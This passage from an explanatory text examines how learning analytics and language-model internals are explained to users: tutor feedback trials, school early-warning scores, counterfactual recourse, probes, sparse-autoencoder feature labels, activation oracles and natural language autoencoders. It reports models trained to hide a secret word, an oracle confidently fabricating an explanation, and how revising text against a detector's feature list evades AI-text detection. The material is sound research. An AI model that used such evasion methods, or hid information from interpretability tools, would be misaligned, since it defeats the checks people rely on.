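While the dashboards above describe students, feedback on classroom talk describes the teacher, who can change what she says in the next lesson. Demszky and colleagues tested this feedback with 1,030 volunteer tutors on Schoolhouse.world, a free online platform. The tutors, mostly high-school students, taught groups of up to ten the mathematics for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

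Software first transcribes each recorded session and then computes several measures:

- The tutor's talk time is her share of all speaking time.
- The participation rate is the share of learners present who speak at least once.
- To count how often the tutor draws out learners' ideas, one model finds the questions in the transcript and a second picks out those that press for reasoning or accuracy.
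- Another model measures uptake, which is how far the tutor builds on what learners say.

The researchers convert counts to hourly rates so that sessions don't look livelier just because they are longer. The classifiers record that a move happened but not whether it was good, and they become less reliable when a session differs from the lessons in their training data.

Before the next session, the tutor sees a window with her talk time and the participation rate, each beside her previous figure and the average for all tutors at the same point in the course. It also shows up to three moments from her transcript and an example from another tutor. In about every other message, GPT-4 Turbo adds one to three suggestions based on the transcript, and the tutor can write down what she plans to do. The quoted moments probably help a lot, because a tutor who sees one of her own questions knows what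 to repeat, whereas a count such as "You pressed for reasoning four times an hour" is hard to act on.

A randomly chosen third of the tutors got no feedback, and another third got these messages. The last third also got the messages, and their learners got one about how much of the talk had come from learners. In both four-week courses in the trial, the messages to tutors raised eliciting, uptake and learners' reasoning by 8% to 15%. (If a tutor drew out ideas 20 times an hour, a 10% rise would mean 22 times.) The rise in reasoning is the most convincing result, because neither tutors nor learners saw that measure and so could not aim at it.

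Tutors' share of the talk did not change. It averaged 91.5% in the group without feedback, so all the learners together spoke for about five minutes in every hour of talk. Tutors said in interviews that they asked the recommended questions but often got no response. The message to learners had no further effect, possibly because it gave one figure for the whole group, so a learner who had talked constantly read the same message as one who had said nothing. Some learners also preferred to listen.

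Earlier randomized trials, which Demszky and colleagues summarize, point the same way about what such feedback can change:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Online mentoring | Mentors talked 5% less and took up 10% more student ideas |
| Large online course | Instructors took up 13% more student contributions |
| School classrooms | Teachers asked 20% more focusing questions, which probe students' own thinking, but other measures of talk did not change |
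| One-to-one tutoring with a live display of talk time | Students' share of the talk rose by 13% to 14% |

These are among the better results for turning learning data into explanations. The tutors got a few figures, each tied to something they had said and could say differently. Even so, feedback mostly changed the behaviour of the person who read it. It had much less effect on the people responding to that person, except in one-to-one tutoring, where only the student can speak when the tutor stops talking.

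### A risk factor is not a lever

A tutor can ask more questions just by deciding to. The invented student can't do the same with most of the factors in her SHAP table. Whether a factor predicts failure, whether it causes failure and whether anyone can change it are separate matters, and her factors combine them differently:

| Factor | Predicts failure? | Would changing it help her? | Can anyone change it? |
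|---|---|---|---|
| Missed submissions | Strongly | Probably, if the work counts towards the grade or teaches her something | Partly, if the course accepts late work |
| Falling quiz average | Fairly strongly | Better understanding would help, but the average only records it | Not directly |
| Long commute | Slightly | Unknown | Hardly, though the school could move a class online |
| Frequent logins | Slightly, in her favour | Probably not | Very easily |
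| Last year's failed course (the second student) | Strongly | Perhaps, by teaching the missing material | The result itself, no |

The model supplies only the second column. The factor that is easiest to change, logins, is also one of the least likely to help.

Even where a factor really is a cause, the pattern in past data can greatly exaggerate its effect. Take 100 students who missed work, of whom 60 failed, and 100 who handed everything in, of whom 20 failed. Handing in work seems to cut the risk by 40 points. Now suppose that many of these students have night jobs, which the school doesn't record:

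| | Missed work | Handed in work |
|---|---|---|
| Night job | 56 of 80 fail (70%) | 12 of 20 fail (60%) |
| No night job | 4 of 20 fail (20%) | 8 of 80 fail (10%) |
| All | 60 of 100 fail | 20 of 100 fail |

Among students with night jobs, those who hand in their work fail 10 percentage points less often than those who don't, and the same is true among students without night jobs. If handing in work causes this difference, getting all 100 students in the first column to do so would reduce failures from 60 to 50, not to 20. A model that predicts from submissions alone would be well calibrated on these students but a bad guide to how much a reminder could achieve.

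### "Had you submitted two more assignments"

Instead of listing factors, some systems give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the reader what would have changed the result. If the school flags students at 0.50, a program can rerun the model with different inputs until the invented student's estimate falls below that. It might find that her estimate would have been 0.49 with four missed submissions instead of six. The message would then read, "Had you submitted two more assignments, the system would not have flagged you."

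In general, the program looks for the cheapest change that gets a different result:

$$\min_{z \in A} \; c(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) < t$$

Here *x* stands for the student's actual data, *z* for the altered data, *f* for the model and *t* for the threshold. *A* is the set of changes the developer allows, which should exclude making her younger or changing where she lives. The function *c*(*x*, *z*) measures how much effort a change takes, which is hard to estimate. A smaller fall in her quiz average might also have brought her estimate to 0.49. She will hear about the assignments if the developer assumed that two of them take less work than a few more marks on each quiz, and about the quizzes otherwise. A student with a night job and a good memory may find the quiz marks easier.

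Counterfactuals are attractive because they are short and concrete, and because the reader doesn't need to know what a baseline is. They can describe the model accurately, but using them as advice requires further assumptions. The student can't go back and submit the work in October, so the advice assumes that handing it in now would count the same. It also assumes that the school will use the same model next time, but Wisconsin trains new models every year. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), which covers methods for helping people reverse a model's decision, lists a fixed model and an unchanging world among the usual hidden assumptions. Even if the estimate falls as predicted, her real risk may barely change, as the students with night jobs show. The simulated gains from iLLuMinaTE's explanations had the same weakness.

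*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review in which only 21% of studies had tested their counterfactual method with users, and 7% had compared methods in user tests. Researchers had mostly judged counterfactuals by mathematical measures, such as how few inputs they change. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) challenge the assumption behind much of this work that counterfactuals are the natural way to help someone get a different decision.

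There is good reason to doubt that a single counterfactual would be enough for a student like the invented one. It gives her one route, chosen by a program that has no information about how she spends her evenings. She might do better with two or three factors she could work on, evidence of what has helped similar students, and a conversation with her tutor about which factors are realistic to change. If the school also includes the counterfactual, "the model's estimate would fall to 49%" is safer wording than "you would be on track to pass".

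### Wisconsin's accurate predictions

Wisconsin's early-warning system, DEWS, makes good predictions, but the school system has little evidence about what to do with them. Perdomo and colleagues checked its scores for about 215,000 eighth-graders and found an AUC of 0.80, which means the scores distinguished fairly well between students who graduated on time and those who didn't.

Read as probabilities, the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, by different amounts for different groups. An 80% on-time graduation rate corresponded to scores of around 0.35 for White students and around 0.60 for non-White students. A program that reported a White student's score of 0.35 as "a 35% chance of graduating" would have been wrong by 45 percentage points. Perdomo and colleagues call the miscalibration benign for ranking students overall, since higher scores still went with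 higher graduation rates. But a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached White students before non-White students with the same real risk.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated that changing a student's label from moderate risk to high risk raised graduation by about five points, with an interval that included zero. They estimated a gain of 2.2 points for changing the label from low to moderate risk, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

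The labels may still have helped. Five points is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, so if the estimate is right, the label did a lot of good. But the comparison had only 1,888 students near the cut-off for high risk, too few to tell whether the label helped. It also doesn't measure the label's effect on students far below the cut-off, who may have needed help most.

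Little is known about what schools did after seeing a label. Liu and colleagues note that the state collected no systematic data on the help students received. Ten years of labels therefore provide almost no evidence about whether tutoring, counselling or a phone call home works best for a student with a red mark.

Earlier trials of other early-warning systems were not much more encouraging. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, schools that got a system had slightly less chronic absence after a year. Perdomo and colleagues say that the trial found no effect on its other outcomes, including suspensions and low grades, and that a second trial in 41 schools had similar results. But *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the first trial as evidence that such systems can reduce course failure as well as absence. Neither account mentions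 a gain in graduation.

Perdomo and colleagues argue for choosing by school and district instead, because individual records add little. Within a single Wisconsin school, students' recorded information, including test scores, was only weakly related to who graduated. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions at this level are also far easier to act on. They are much easier to explain too, because people can understand "a third of students at this school don't graduate on time" without help.

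The argument depends on the available help working about equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If a programme helps only students who have fallen behind in algebra, for example, a school still has to find those students. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

Labelling a school may also spare individual students a label. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a student writes that the words "high risk" are unmotivating for those who are struggling. A former student told The Markup that listing children this way means "you're not even giving them a chance". These are a few people's reactions, and most students never knew they had a label. But a label can still affect them by lowering a teacher's expectations, and students who saw their own risk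 on a dashboard would also lose the protection of not knowing.

### A ledger of estimated benefits

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) starts from an estimate of which students would benefit from advanced mathematics, whereas DEWS estimates which students are at risk. The study used records of 9,167 American students to estimate how much taking Advanced Placement or International Baccalaureate mathematics raises the chance of enrolling in a four-year college. It compared students who took this path with others who had similar backgrounds and earlier results. The estimated benefit averaged 23 percentage points.

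The next step is to break down each student's estimate into a ledger. For the mathematics entry, say, the method takes students whose scores fall in a narrow band and records how the estimated benefit changes as their scores move from one end of the band to the other. It adds up these changes band by band. Because it only ever makes small changes to real students, it avoids the impossible combinations that can distort some SHAP values. The ledger also has a residual, for whatever the other entries leave unexplained. Pan and colleagues print this one:

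| Entry | Student's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit | | +0.2289 |
| Type of school | Catholic or other private | −0.0463 |
| Mathematics achievement | 70.41 (above average) | −0.0409 |
| Socio-economic status | −0.373 (below average) | +0.0382 |
| Student's own expectation | Bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
| Mathematics achievement combined with school climate | 70.41 and −0.85 | −0.0156 |
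| Residual | | +0.0201 |
| Estimated benefit | | +0.2150 |

A minus sign here means that advanced mathematics adds less to the likelihood of college for students with good mathematics results, not that good results make college less likely.

A large language model then turns the ledger into prose. It must state each entry's value and contribution, and it may add an interpretation only from a fixed pool of phrases, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". A program generates these phrases from the overall patterns in the estimates. Entries without a simple direction, such as the type of school, get no phrase, which stops the language model from making up a reason why private schools matter. An automatic audit checks that the ledger adds up and that every number in the prose comes from it, and the system repairs texts that fail.

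Pan and colleagues then trained a small model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, on about 7,300 of these texts. The model produces the estimate, the ledger, the prose and a recommendation from the student's background facts alone. It runs on a laptop without a network connection, so a school doesn't have to send student records to an outside company. Writing the training texts cost less than $4.

On 1,834 new students, 98.8% of the small model's texts passed the audit. But the audit compares each text with a ledger that the small model also wrote, and that ledger can be wrong. For the student in the table, the small model's ledger adds up perfectly, but it puts the benefit at 0.3292 instead of 0.2150. The model gave the combination of mathematics and school climate as +0.0731, when the original entry was −0.0156, and called it the strongest factor in the student's favour. It also left out mathematics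 achievement and added that the student was male.

The recommendations were worse. The original method advised 34 of the 1,834 students against advanced mathematics, while the small model advised none against it. The two therefore agreed 98.1% of the time, the same rate as a program that recommends the course to everyone. Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew every student's true benefit. When about 97% of simulated students benefited and the estimates were realistically noisy, the small model recommended the treatment to every student who would be harmed by it. Most of that failure came from the noisy estimates, which already led to the wrong advice for 93% of those students. The model's prose was as fluent and as consistent with its ledger as when the estimates were perfect.

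### What would a family understand?

In the text for the student in the table, a below-average socio-economic status "raises the benefit by +0.0382". If this were shortened for a parent to "low socio-economic status raises the benefit", it would pass the audit because the sign is right. But a parent could reasonably take it to mean that being poor is an advantage, that their child is more likely to reach college than richer classmates, or that the course is meant for poor children.

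Pan and colleagues estimate that advanced mathematics raises the chance of going to college by about 29 percentage points for the quarter of students with the lowest socio-economic status and about 13.5 points for the quarter with the highest. Suppose it raises one student's chance from 30% to 59%, and a better-off student's from 75% to 88.5%. The first student benefits more but is still much less likely to go. The better-off student may gain less because she would probably have gone anyway. That explanation would help a parent more than anything in the phrase pool, but the pool excludes it because the estimates don't establish it.

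The text also omits the residual, although at +0.0201 it is larger than the last entry the text describes, so a parent who added up the stated contributions would get 0.1949 instead of 0.2150. More seriously, the recommendation is to enroll the student in the course, while the data record whether a student had passed an advanced mathematics exam at least once. A student who takes the course and fails the exam may gain much less. And the estimate is causal only if the records include everything that affects both passing the exam and going to college, an assumption that Pan and colleagues acknowledge nobody can test with the data. Determination, for example, probably affects both, and no column records it directly.

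A version for the family might say: "In past records, students who passed an advanced mathematics exam went to four-year colleges more often than similar students who didn't pass one. The difference was larger for students whose families had lower incomes and less education. We can't be sure that the exam was the reason, or that your child would see the same difference." This version is longer than the original, has no decimals, and doesn't call any child "low".

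The phrase pool makes this kind of rewriting practical. It had only six phrases in this study, and the same six would go to thousands of families. A school could show each phrase to a dozen parents, ask them what it means and rewrite the ones they misunderstand. It couldn't test every sentence this way with free text, because each family would get a different one.

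## Showing a language model's internal states as labels and bars

Each of Pan and colleagues' six phrases refers to a named column, such as mathematics achievement, so a school can test the phrases on parents. A language model's activations don't come with names, so a developer who wants to show them to users has to supply some. The developer can choose a property, such as the user's age, and train a probe to read it from the activations. Alternatively, the developer can use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into thousands of features, then have another language model name them.

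### From 5,120 numbers to a percentage

With activation *a*, weights *w* (one for each number in *a*) and a constant *b*, a probe's score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and the constant is −0.5. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, and adding these to the constant gives 0.6. The logistic function converts 0.6 to about 0.65, which a dashboard might show as "college-educated: 65%".

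To set the weights, a developer collects conversations with users whose education is known, runs the language model on each, saves the activations and adjusts the weights until the scores match the known answers as closely as possible. The language model doesn't change. For the TalkTuner dashboard, Chen and colleagues used role-played conversations, in which a language model played a user with a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This gave them plenty of examples with known answers, but real users rarely reveal these traits so clearly. If 100 real users see a bar at 65%, the training doesn't guarantee that about 65 of them went to college.

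Users can also change the dashboard's settings. If a user changes the education level shown for her, the program pushes the model's activations in the direction that a second set of probes, the control probes, link to the new level. The model writes its next reply from the altered activations. She can ask the same question under two settings and compare the replies. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) tested a similar control, with sliders for preferences such as cost and ambiance.

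In Chen and colleagues' user study, participants appreciated seeing the readings and felt more in control. The dashboard also helped them expose biased behaviour in the chatbot. This second finding is more useful, because users can feel in control even when the display is wrong.

On a screen, "probably a college graduate" looks the same whether it comes from a model's activations or from another program reading the chat. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), for example, showed 18 people in the United States what a language-model pipeline could infer about them from their ChatGPT history. According to the paper, these inferences do not directly represent how a commercial system models its users.

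### What the wording already gives away

If users write things like "as a mother of two", a program that only looks for certain phrases could identify their gender nearly as well as a probe with 95% accuracy. The probe's accuracy alone wouldn't prove that the model has formed a picture of the user.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is what a simple classifier achieves from surface features of the text, such as short sequences of words or letters. The ceiling is the best score possible with everything the model received. The probe's share of the gap is

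$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Some published probes predict whether a statement is true. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, the wording alone sets a floor of 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy, so a probe score of 0.97 would mean little. When researchers trained probes on those statements and tested them on translations between Spanish and English, the floor was only 0.49 and the probes still scored 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, *U* is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94, so the same score is strong evidence in this test.

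For TalkTuner, Garg found a floor of 0.92 to 0.98. The probes behind the bars scored 0.94 to 0.98, which is within the floor's margin of error, and the control probes scored below the floor. The floor dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 when the classifier was trained on conversations written by one language model and tested on conversations written by another. Because the role-players wrote their messages to reveal the attribute, these accuracies cannot show whether the model represents its users' attributes.

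The text beside a bar should therefore depend on the evidence:

| Text beside the bar | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "A classifier that reads the model's activations guesses that you are a woman." | The probe's accuracy on real users |
| "The model has worked out that you are a woman." | Accuracy well above what the wording alone allows |
| "The model is answering you as a woman." | Proof that this reading affects the replies |

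If replies change when the user changes a setting in TalkTuner, that is some evidence for the last sentence. But it shows that the model responds to the change, which doesn't prove that the model was using the same information beforehand.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for more direct evidence by tracing which neurons lead to a model's guess about the user. The study prompted the model to state a guess so that there was one to trace. For example, a user mentions lifting weights at the gym and then asks for the infobox from an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The study calls this dataset "relatively contrived", and an ordinary chat about train times would contain no stated guess about the user.

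*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets non-experts try a simpler causal test. The user writes two nearly identical prompts, copies part of the model's internal state from one into the other, and sees whether the answer changes. In a study with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used an existing teaching tool. The comparison of what the two groups learned was inconclusive.

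### A chart of a chatbot's personality

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a display for people who design their own chatbots. The designer writes instructions, such as "be supportive", and a circular chart shows how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic (prone to flattery) the chatbot is likely to be.

To measure empathy, the researchers had a small Llama model respond to 40 situations, under five instructions to be empathetic and five to be detached. They averaged the activations for each kind of response and subtracted one average from the other. The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. The score for a designer's instructions is how far their activation, *a*, extends in that direction:

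$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The program then divides a positive score by the highest score the researchers got from instructions meant to express the trait as strongly as possible. So "empathetic: 30%" means 30% of that maximum, though a designer could easily misread it as a 30% chance of an empathetic reply.

The labels also go beyond what the researchers measured. A chatbot with a negative score for sycophancy is labeled "honest", but a chatbot that never flatters anyone can still lie. One with a negative score for hallucination is labeled "truthful", and that score was the least reliable of the eight. When the researchers wrote instructions calling for set levels of each trait, the level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in five of the scores but only 34% for hallucination. The chart's segments are drawn the same way for all eight scores, so readers can't tell from them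 that some scores are less reliable.

Eighty Americans recruited online each designed a chatbot for emotional support, some with the chart and some without. Before chatting, they predicted its traits, and their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their chatbots, but this assumes the scores are right, and some of the mismatch could come from how the researchers scaled them. People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more but did not revise its instructions more often. The chart may simply have reassured them, which would be good only if the scores predict how the chatbot behaves in a real conversation.

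### How a feature gets its label

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an activation *x* as a longer list *h*, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 h + b_2$$

The function σ usually turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the following as small as possible:

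$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second is a penalty for using many or large entries. The network therefore learns to describe each activation with a few entries. Each position in the list is a feature. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) turn activations of 768 numbers into 6,144 features. They limit each word or piece of a word to eight active features instead of using a penalty.

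Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea, such as sports statistics. There are far too many features to name by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, do it as follows:

1. They run the documents through the model and sort them into bins by how strongly each one activates the feature.
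2. They take ten documents from across the bins, cut out the passage with the strongest activation in each, and mark the words where the feature is active.
3. A language model reads the passages and writes a description of at most 20 words.
4. The language model then sees the description and 50 documents, and guesses which bin each document came from.
5. The label's score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins. A score of 1 means the guesses put the documents in the right order, and 0 means the description was no help.

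The final score measures how well a language model can use its own description on this collection of documents. It doesn't test whether a teacher would understand the label the same way.

### Accurate measurements with the wrong name

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and looked for the single feature that did best on each. One feature identified Italian content with an AUC of 0.989, which is nearly perfect. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". (Perhaps the texts used to write the label contained Italian surnames in lists of references.)

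If this label appeared during a chat about lasagne, the user would probably think the display was broken, although only the label was wrong. The error would be worse in a chat about Enrico Fermi, because the label would seem to fit and the user would have no reason to doubt it.

A label can also be correct in only one language. Another feature, which responded to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French for "living room" at all. A French-speaking user who saw it stay inactive could wrongly conclude that the model had missed the topic.

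*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports tests of labelled features in a public Llama model. Some fitted their labels well. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. But in a later layer, a feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", and so also to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also responded to exposure in photography.

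The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how often labels fail. Ronge and colleagues argue that a method for safety-critical work shouldn't have failures this easy to find. They also note that it is hard to tell what went wrong in each case, because the feature may combine several ideas, the label may be inaccurate, or the attempt to amplify or suppress the feature may have failed.

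Even experts need more than a label. Kerrigan and colleagues tested their tool, which shows short passages that activate each feature, with five PhD students who study machine-learning interpretability or explainability. The students often wanted to see the whole text a passage came from. A feature may respond differently when a user copies the passage into the tool's test box, because words outside the passage affected the original response. A teacher who sees only a label can't run this test.

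### A good label on a feature that misses

A label can describe every text that activates a feature and still mislead readers about the texts that don't. For example, a moderator who sees that a feature called "harmful requests" is inactive would probably conclude that the conversation contains no harmful requests. The label's score doesn't justify that conclusion, because some harmful requests may not activate the feature.

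Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on texts similar to ones that activate them. For each feature, they took 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

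The new texts might have differed too much from the originals, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare the two without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so most of the misses were due to the features.

About 6% of the well-scored features missed at least half of the new texts, so a dashboard with 100 such features would include about six of them, unmarked. The true share may be higher, because the researchers first removed rare features and those that stopped responding when the examples were shortened. Larger autoencoders, which split activations into more features, missed more texts on average.

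Dugan and colleagues describe how a label can score perfectly and still be too broad. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello". The label "the word Tom" would predict the feature's activity perfectly, even though the feature would not respond to "Tom" after any other word. When they had language models turn some of their labels into exact search patterns, about half fitted almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

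A display should treat an inactive feature as uninformative. It can fairly report "this feature responded here", but reporting "no harmful requests found" requires a separate test of how many harmful requests the feature misses.

### Accusing a student from a card of features

Dugan and colleagues wanted to let people inspect why a program classifies a text as AI-written. They fine-tuned a language model to detect AI-written text, split its activations into features, and kept only features whose labels scored above a threshold (0.7 in the main tests). A simple classifier multiplies each feature's strongest activation in the text by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds that the text is AI-written. The explanation lists the features that contributed most, with their labels.

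These are some of the strongest features from detectors trained on academic peer reviews, where the AI reviews came from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. The counts are the numbers of documents in which each feature appeared:

| Feature (label shortened) | Average effect on log-odds | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | +0.993 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Double colons after bold headings | +0.672 | 11 | 54,293 |
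| The word "potential" | +0.515 | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "See" used to direct the reader elsewhere | −0.836 | 42,744 | 755 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | −0.919 | 78,205 | 10,209 |

Suppose a teacher runs a student's essay through such a detector, and the card labels it as probably AI-written, mainly because of "thorough" and "potential". She can check that both words appear in the essay, but thousands of human reviewers used them too. An effect of +0.515 multiplies the odds by about 1.7, which is modest evidence from one word.

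The features missing from a text may matter more than the ones present. Starting sentences with "I" counts strongly towards human authorship in peer reviews, but many schools tell students not to use "I" in essays. A student who followed that rule would lose some of the best evidence in her favour, and a card that listed only the reasons for suspicion would not show that this evidence was missing.

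Some features may also reflect how researchers collected the texts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. Dugan and colleagues suspect similar shortcuts in the peer reviews because every detector they trained was almost perfect on those reviews. A developer can use the labels to find such features and decide whether to remove them, which is probably a better use of the labels than judging one student.

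The teacher also needs to know how often the detector is wrong. Dugan and colleagues report how many AI texts each version catches when it wrongly flags 5% of human texts. The version built from the fine-tuned detector caught 97% of AI texts from the same source as its training data, but only 49% of those in one unfamiliar set. A version built on the original language model, with an autoencoder adjusted to this kind of text, caught 89% of the AI texts in the unfamiliar set.

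At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the better version would flag about 45 of them and 48 of the 950 human-written ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged students would have written their own work. With the version that catches 49% of AI essays, about two thirds of the flagged students would have written their own work. These rates come from benchmark texts, and the school's own false-alarm rate could be higher or lower.

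The features listed on the card may not be what produced the detector's result, either. Dugan and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. If the explanations were perfectly faithful, each rewrite would change the result by exactly the feature's listed contribution. For peer reviews, the result changed in the expected direction for 89% to 99% of features. For a broader collection of texts, it did so for only 60% to 81%, depending on the version. A teacher who asked the student about "thorough" could be asking about a word that had little to do with the flag.

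Students could also use the card to disguise AI-written essays. Asking a language model only to make a text sound more human changed the verdict for at most 8.7% of AI-written documents. When the model received the list of active features and revised the text three times, the verdict changed for 60% to 100% of them, with less than 40% of the text edited. Students who submitted their own work unaltered could then be easier to flag than those who cheated with the card's help.

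The teacher could justifiably conclude from the card alone that the essay shares some habits with the AI texts in the training data, but not that the student used AI. A double colon after each bold heading would be worth asking about because it was very rare in human reviews, but it could have come from a template or a note-taking app. The student's drafts, the document's edit history and a conversation about the essay's argument would all be better evidence of who wrote it.

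## Describing activations in free text

Unlike probes and feature labels, two newer methods turn an activation into whole sentences, which can mention things nobody thought to look for. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from it. The sentences are easy to read, but some are false, and readers can't tell which ones from the style.

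### Asking an oracle about an activation

To build an oracle, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study, the target. They run the target on some text and save its activations at one layer. The oracle's own prompt names the layer, leaves a placeholder for each activation and ends with a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, a program adds the saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after rescaling *v* to the length of *h*:

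$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 2), the program rescales *v* to length 5, giving (0, 5), and adds it to *h* to get (3, 9). The oracle never receives the text itself, so it has to answer from these altered numbers.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about the text. In the rest, the oracle has to give the words that came just before or after the saved activations.

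Karvonen and colleagues then tried questions unlike any of these. They used 20 copies of a model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. But on one of the three kinds of secret they tested, the oracle did worse than a method that uses only the target's text.

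Going from 4% to 21% is a large improvement for a researcher, who can follow up several guesses. Someone who reads one answer and believes it would still be misled about four times in five. The oracle is also not trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

### Rebuilding the activation from a description

Oracles need training examples with known answers, and nobody knows the true answer to a question like "What is the model planning?" Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the problem by scoring descriptions in a different way. Their verbalizer, a modified copy of the target, receives one activation *h* and writes a description *z* of under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their reconstructor, another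 modified copy, receives only the description and outputs an activation, *R*(*z*). Training tries to make the reconstruction loss as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

This is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

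$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

Training has two stages:

1. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never met an activation where a word should be. For a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the target's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
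2. Reinforcement learning then drops the summaries. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and each earns a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls. Training makes the better-rewarded kinds of description more likely, while a penalty keeps the wording close to the style of the warm start. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

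Claude writes the summaries by guessing a model's thoughts from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and gives the descriptions unknown biases.

An NLA has a clear advantage over an oracle because it works without a question, and a question contains a hint about what answer would sound right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording the question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one of these oracles confidently produced a fabricated explanation involving memorable brand names.

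### "The text rebuilds the activation, so the text is true"

Anthropic, in its announcement for general readers, explains that a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. It is a short step from there to thinking that a good description must be a true one. The argument needs four premises:

1. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation closely.
2. It works from the ordinary meaning of the text and not from a hidden code.
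3. If the ordinary meaning of a text is enough to rebuild an activation, what the text claims is true.
4. True claims about an activation tell the reader what the model is thinking.

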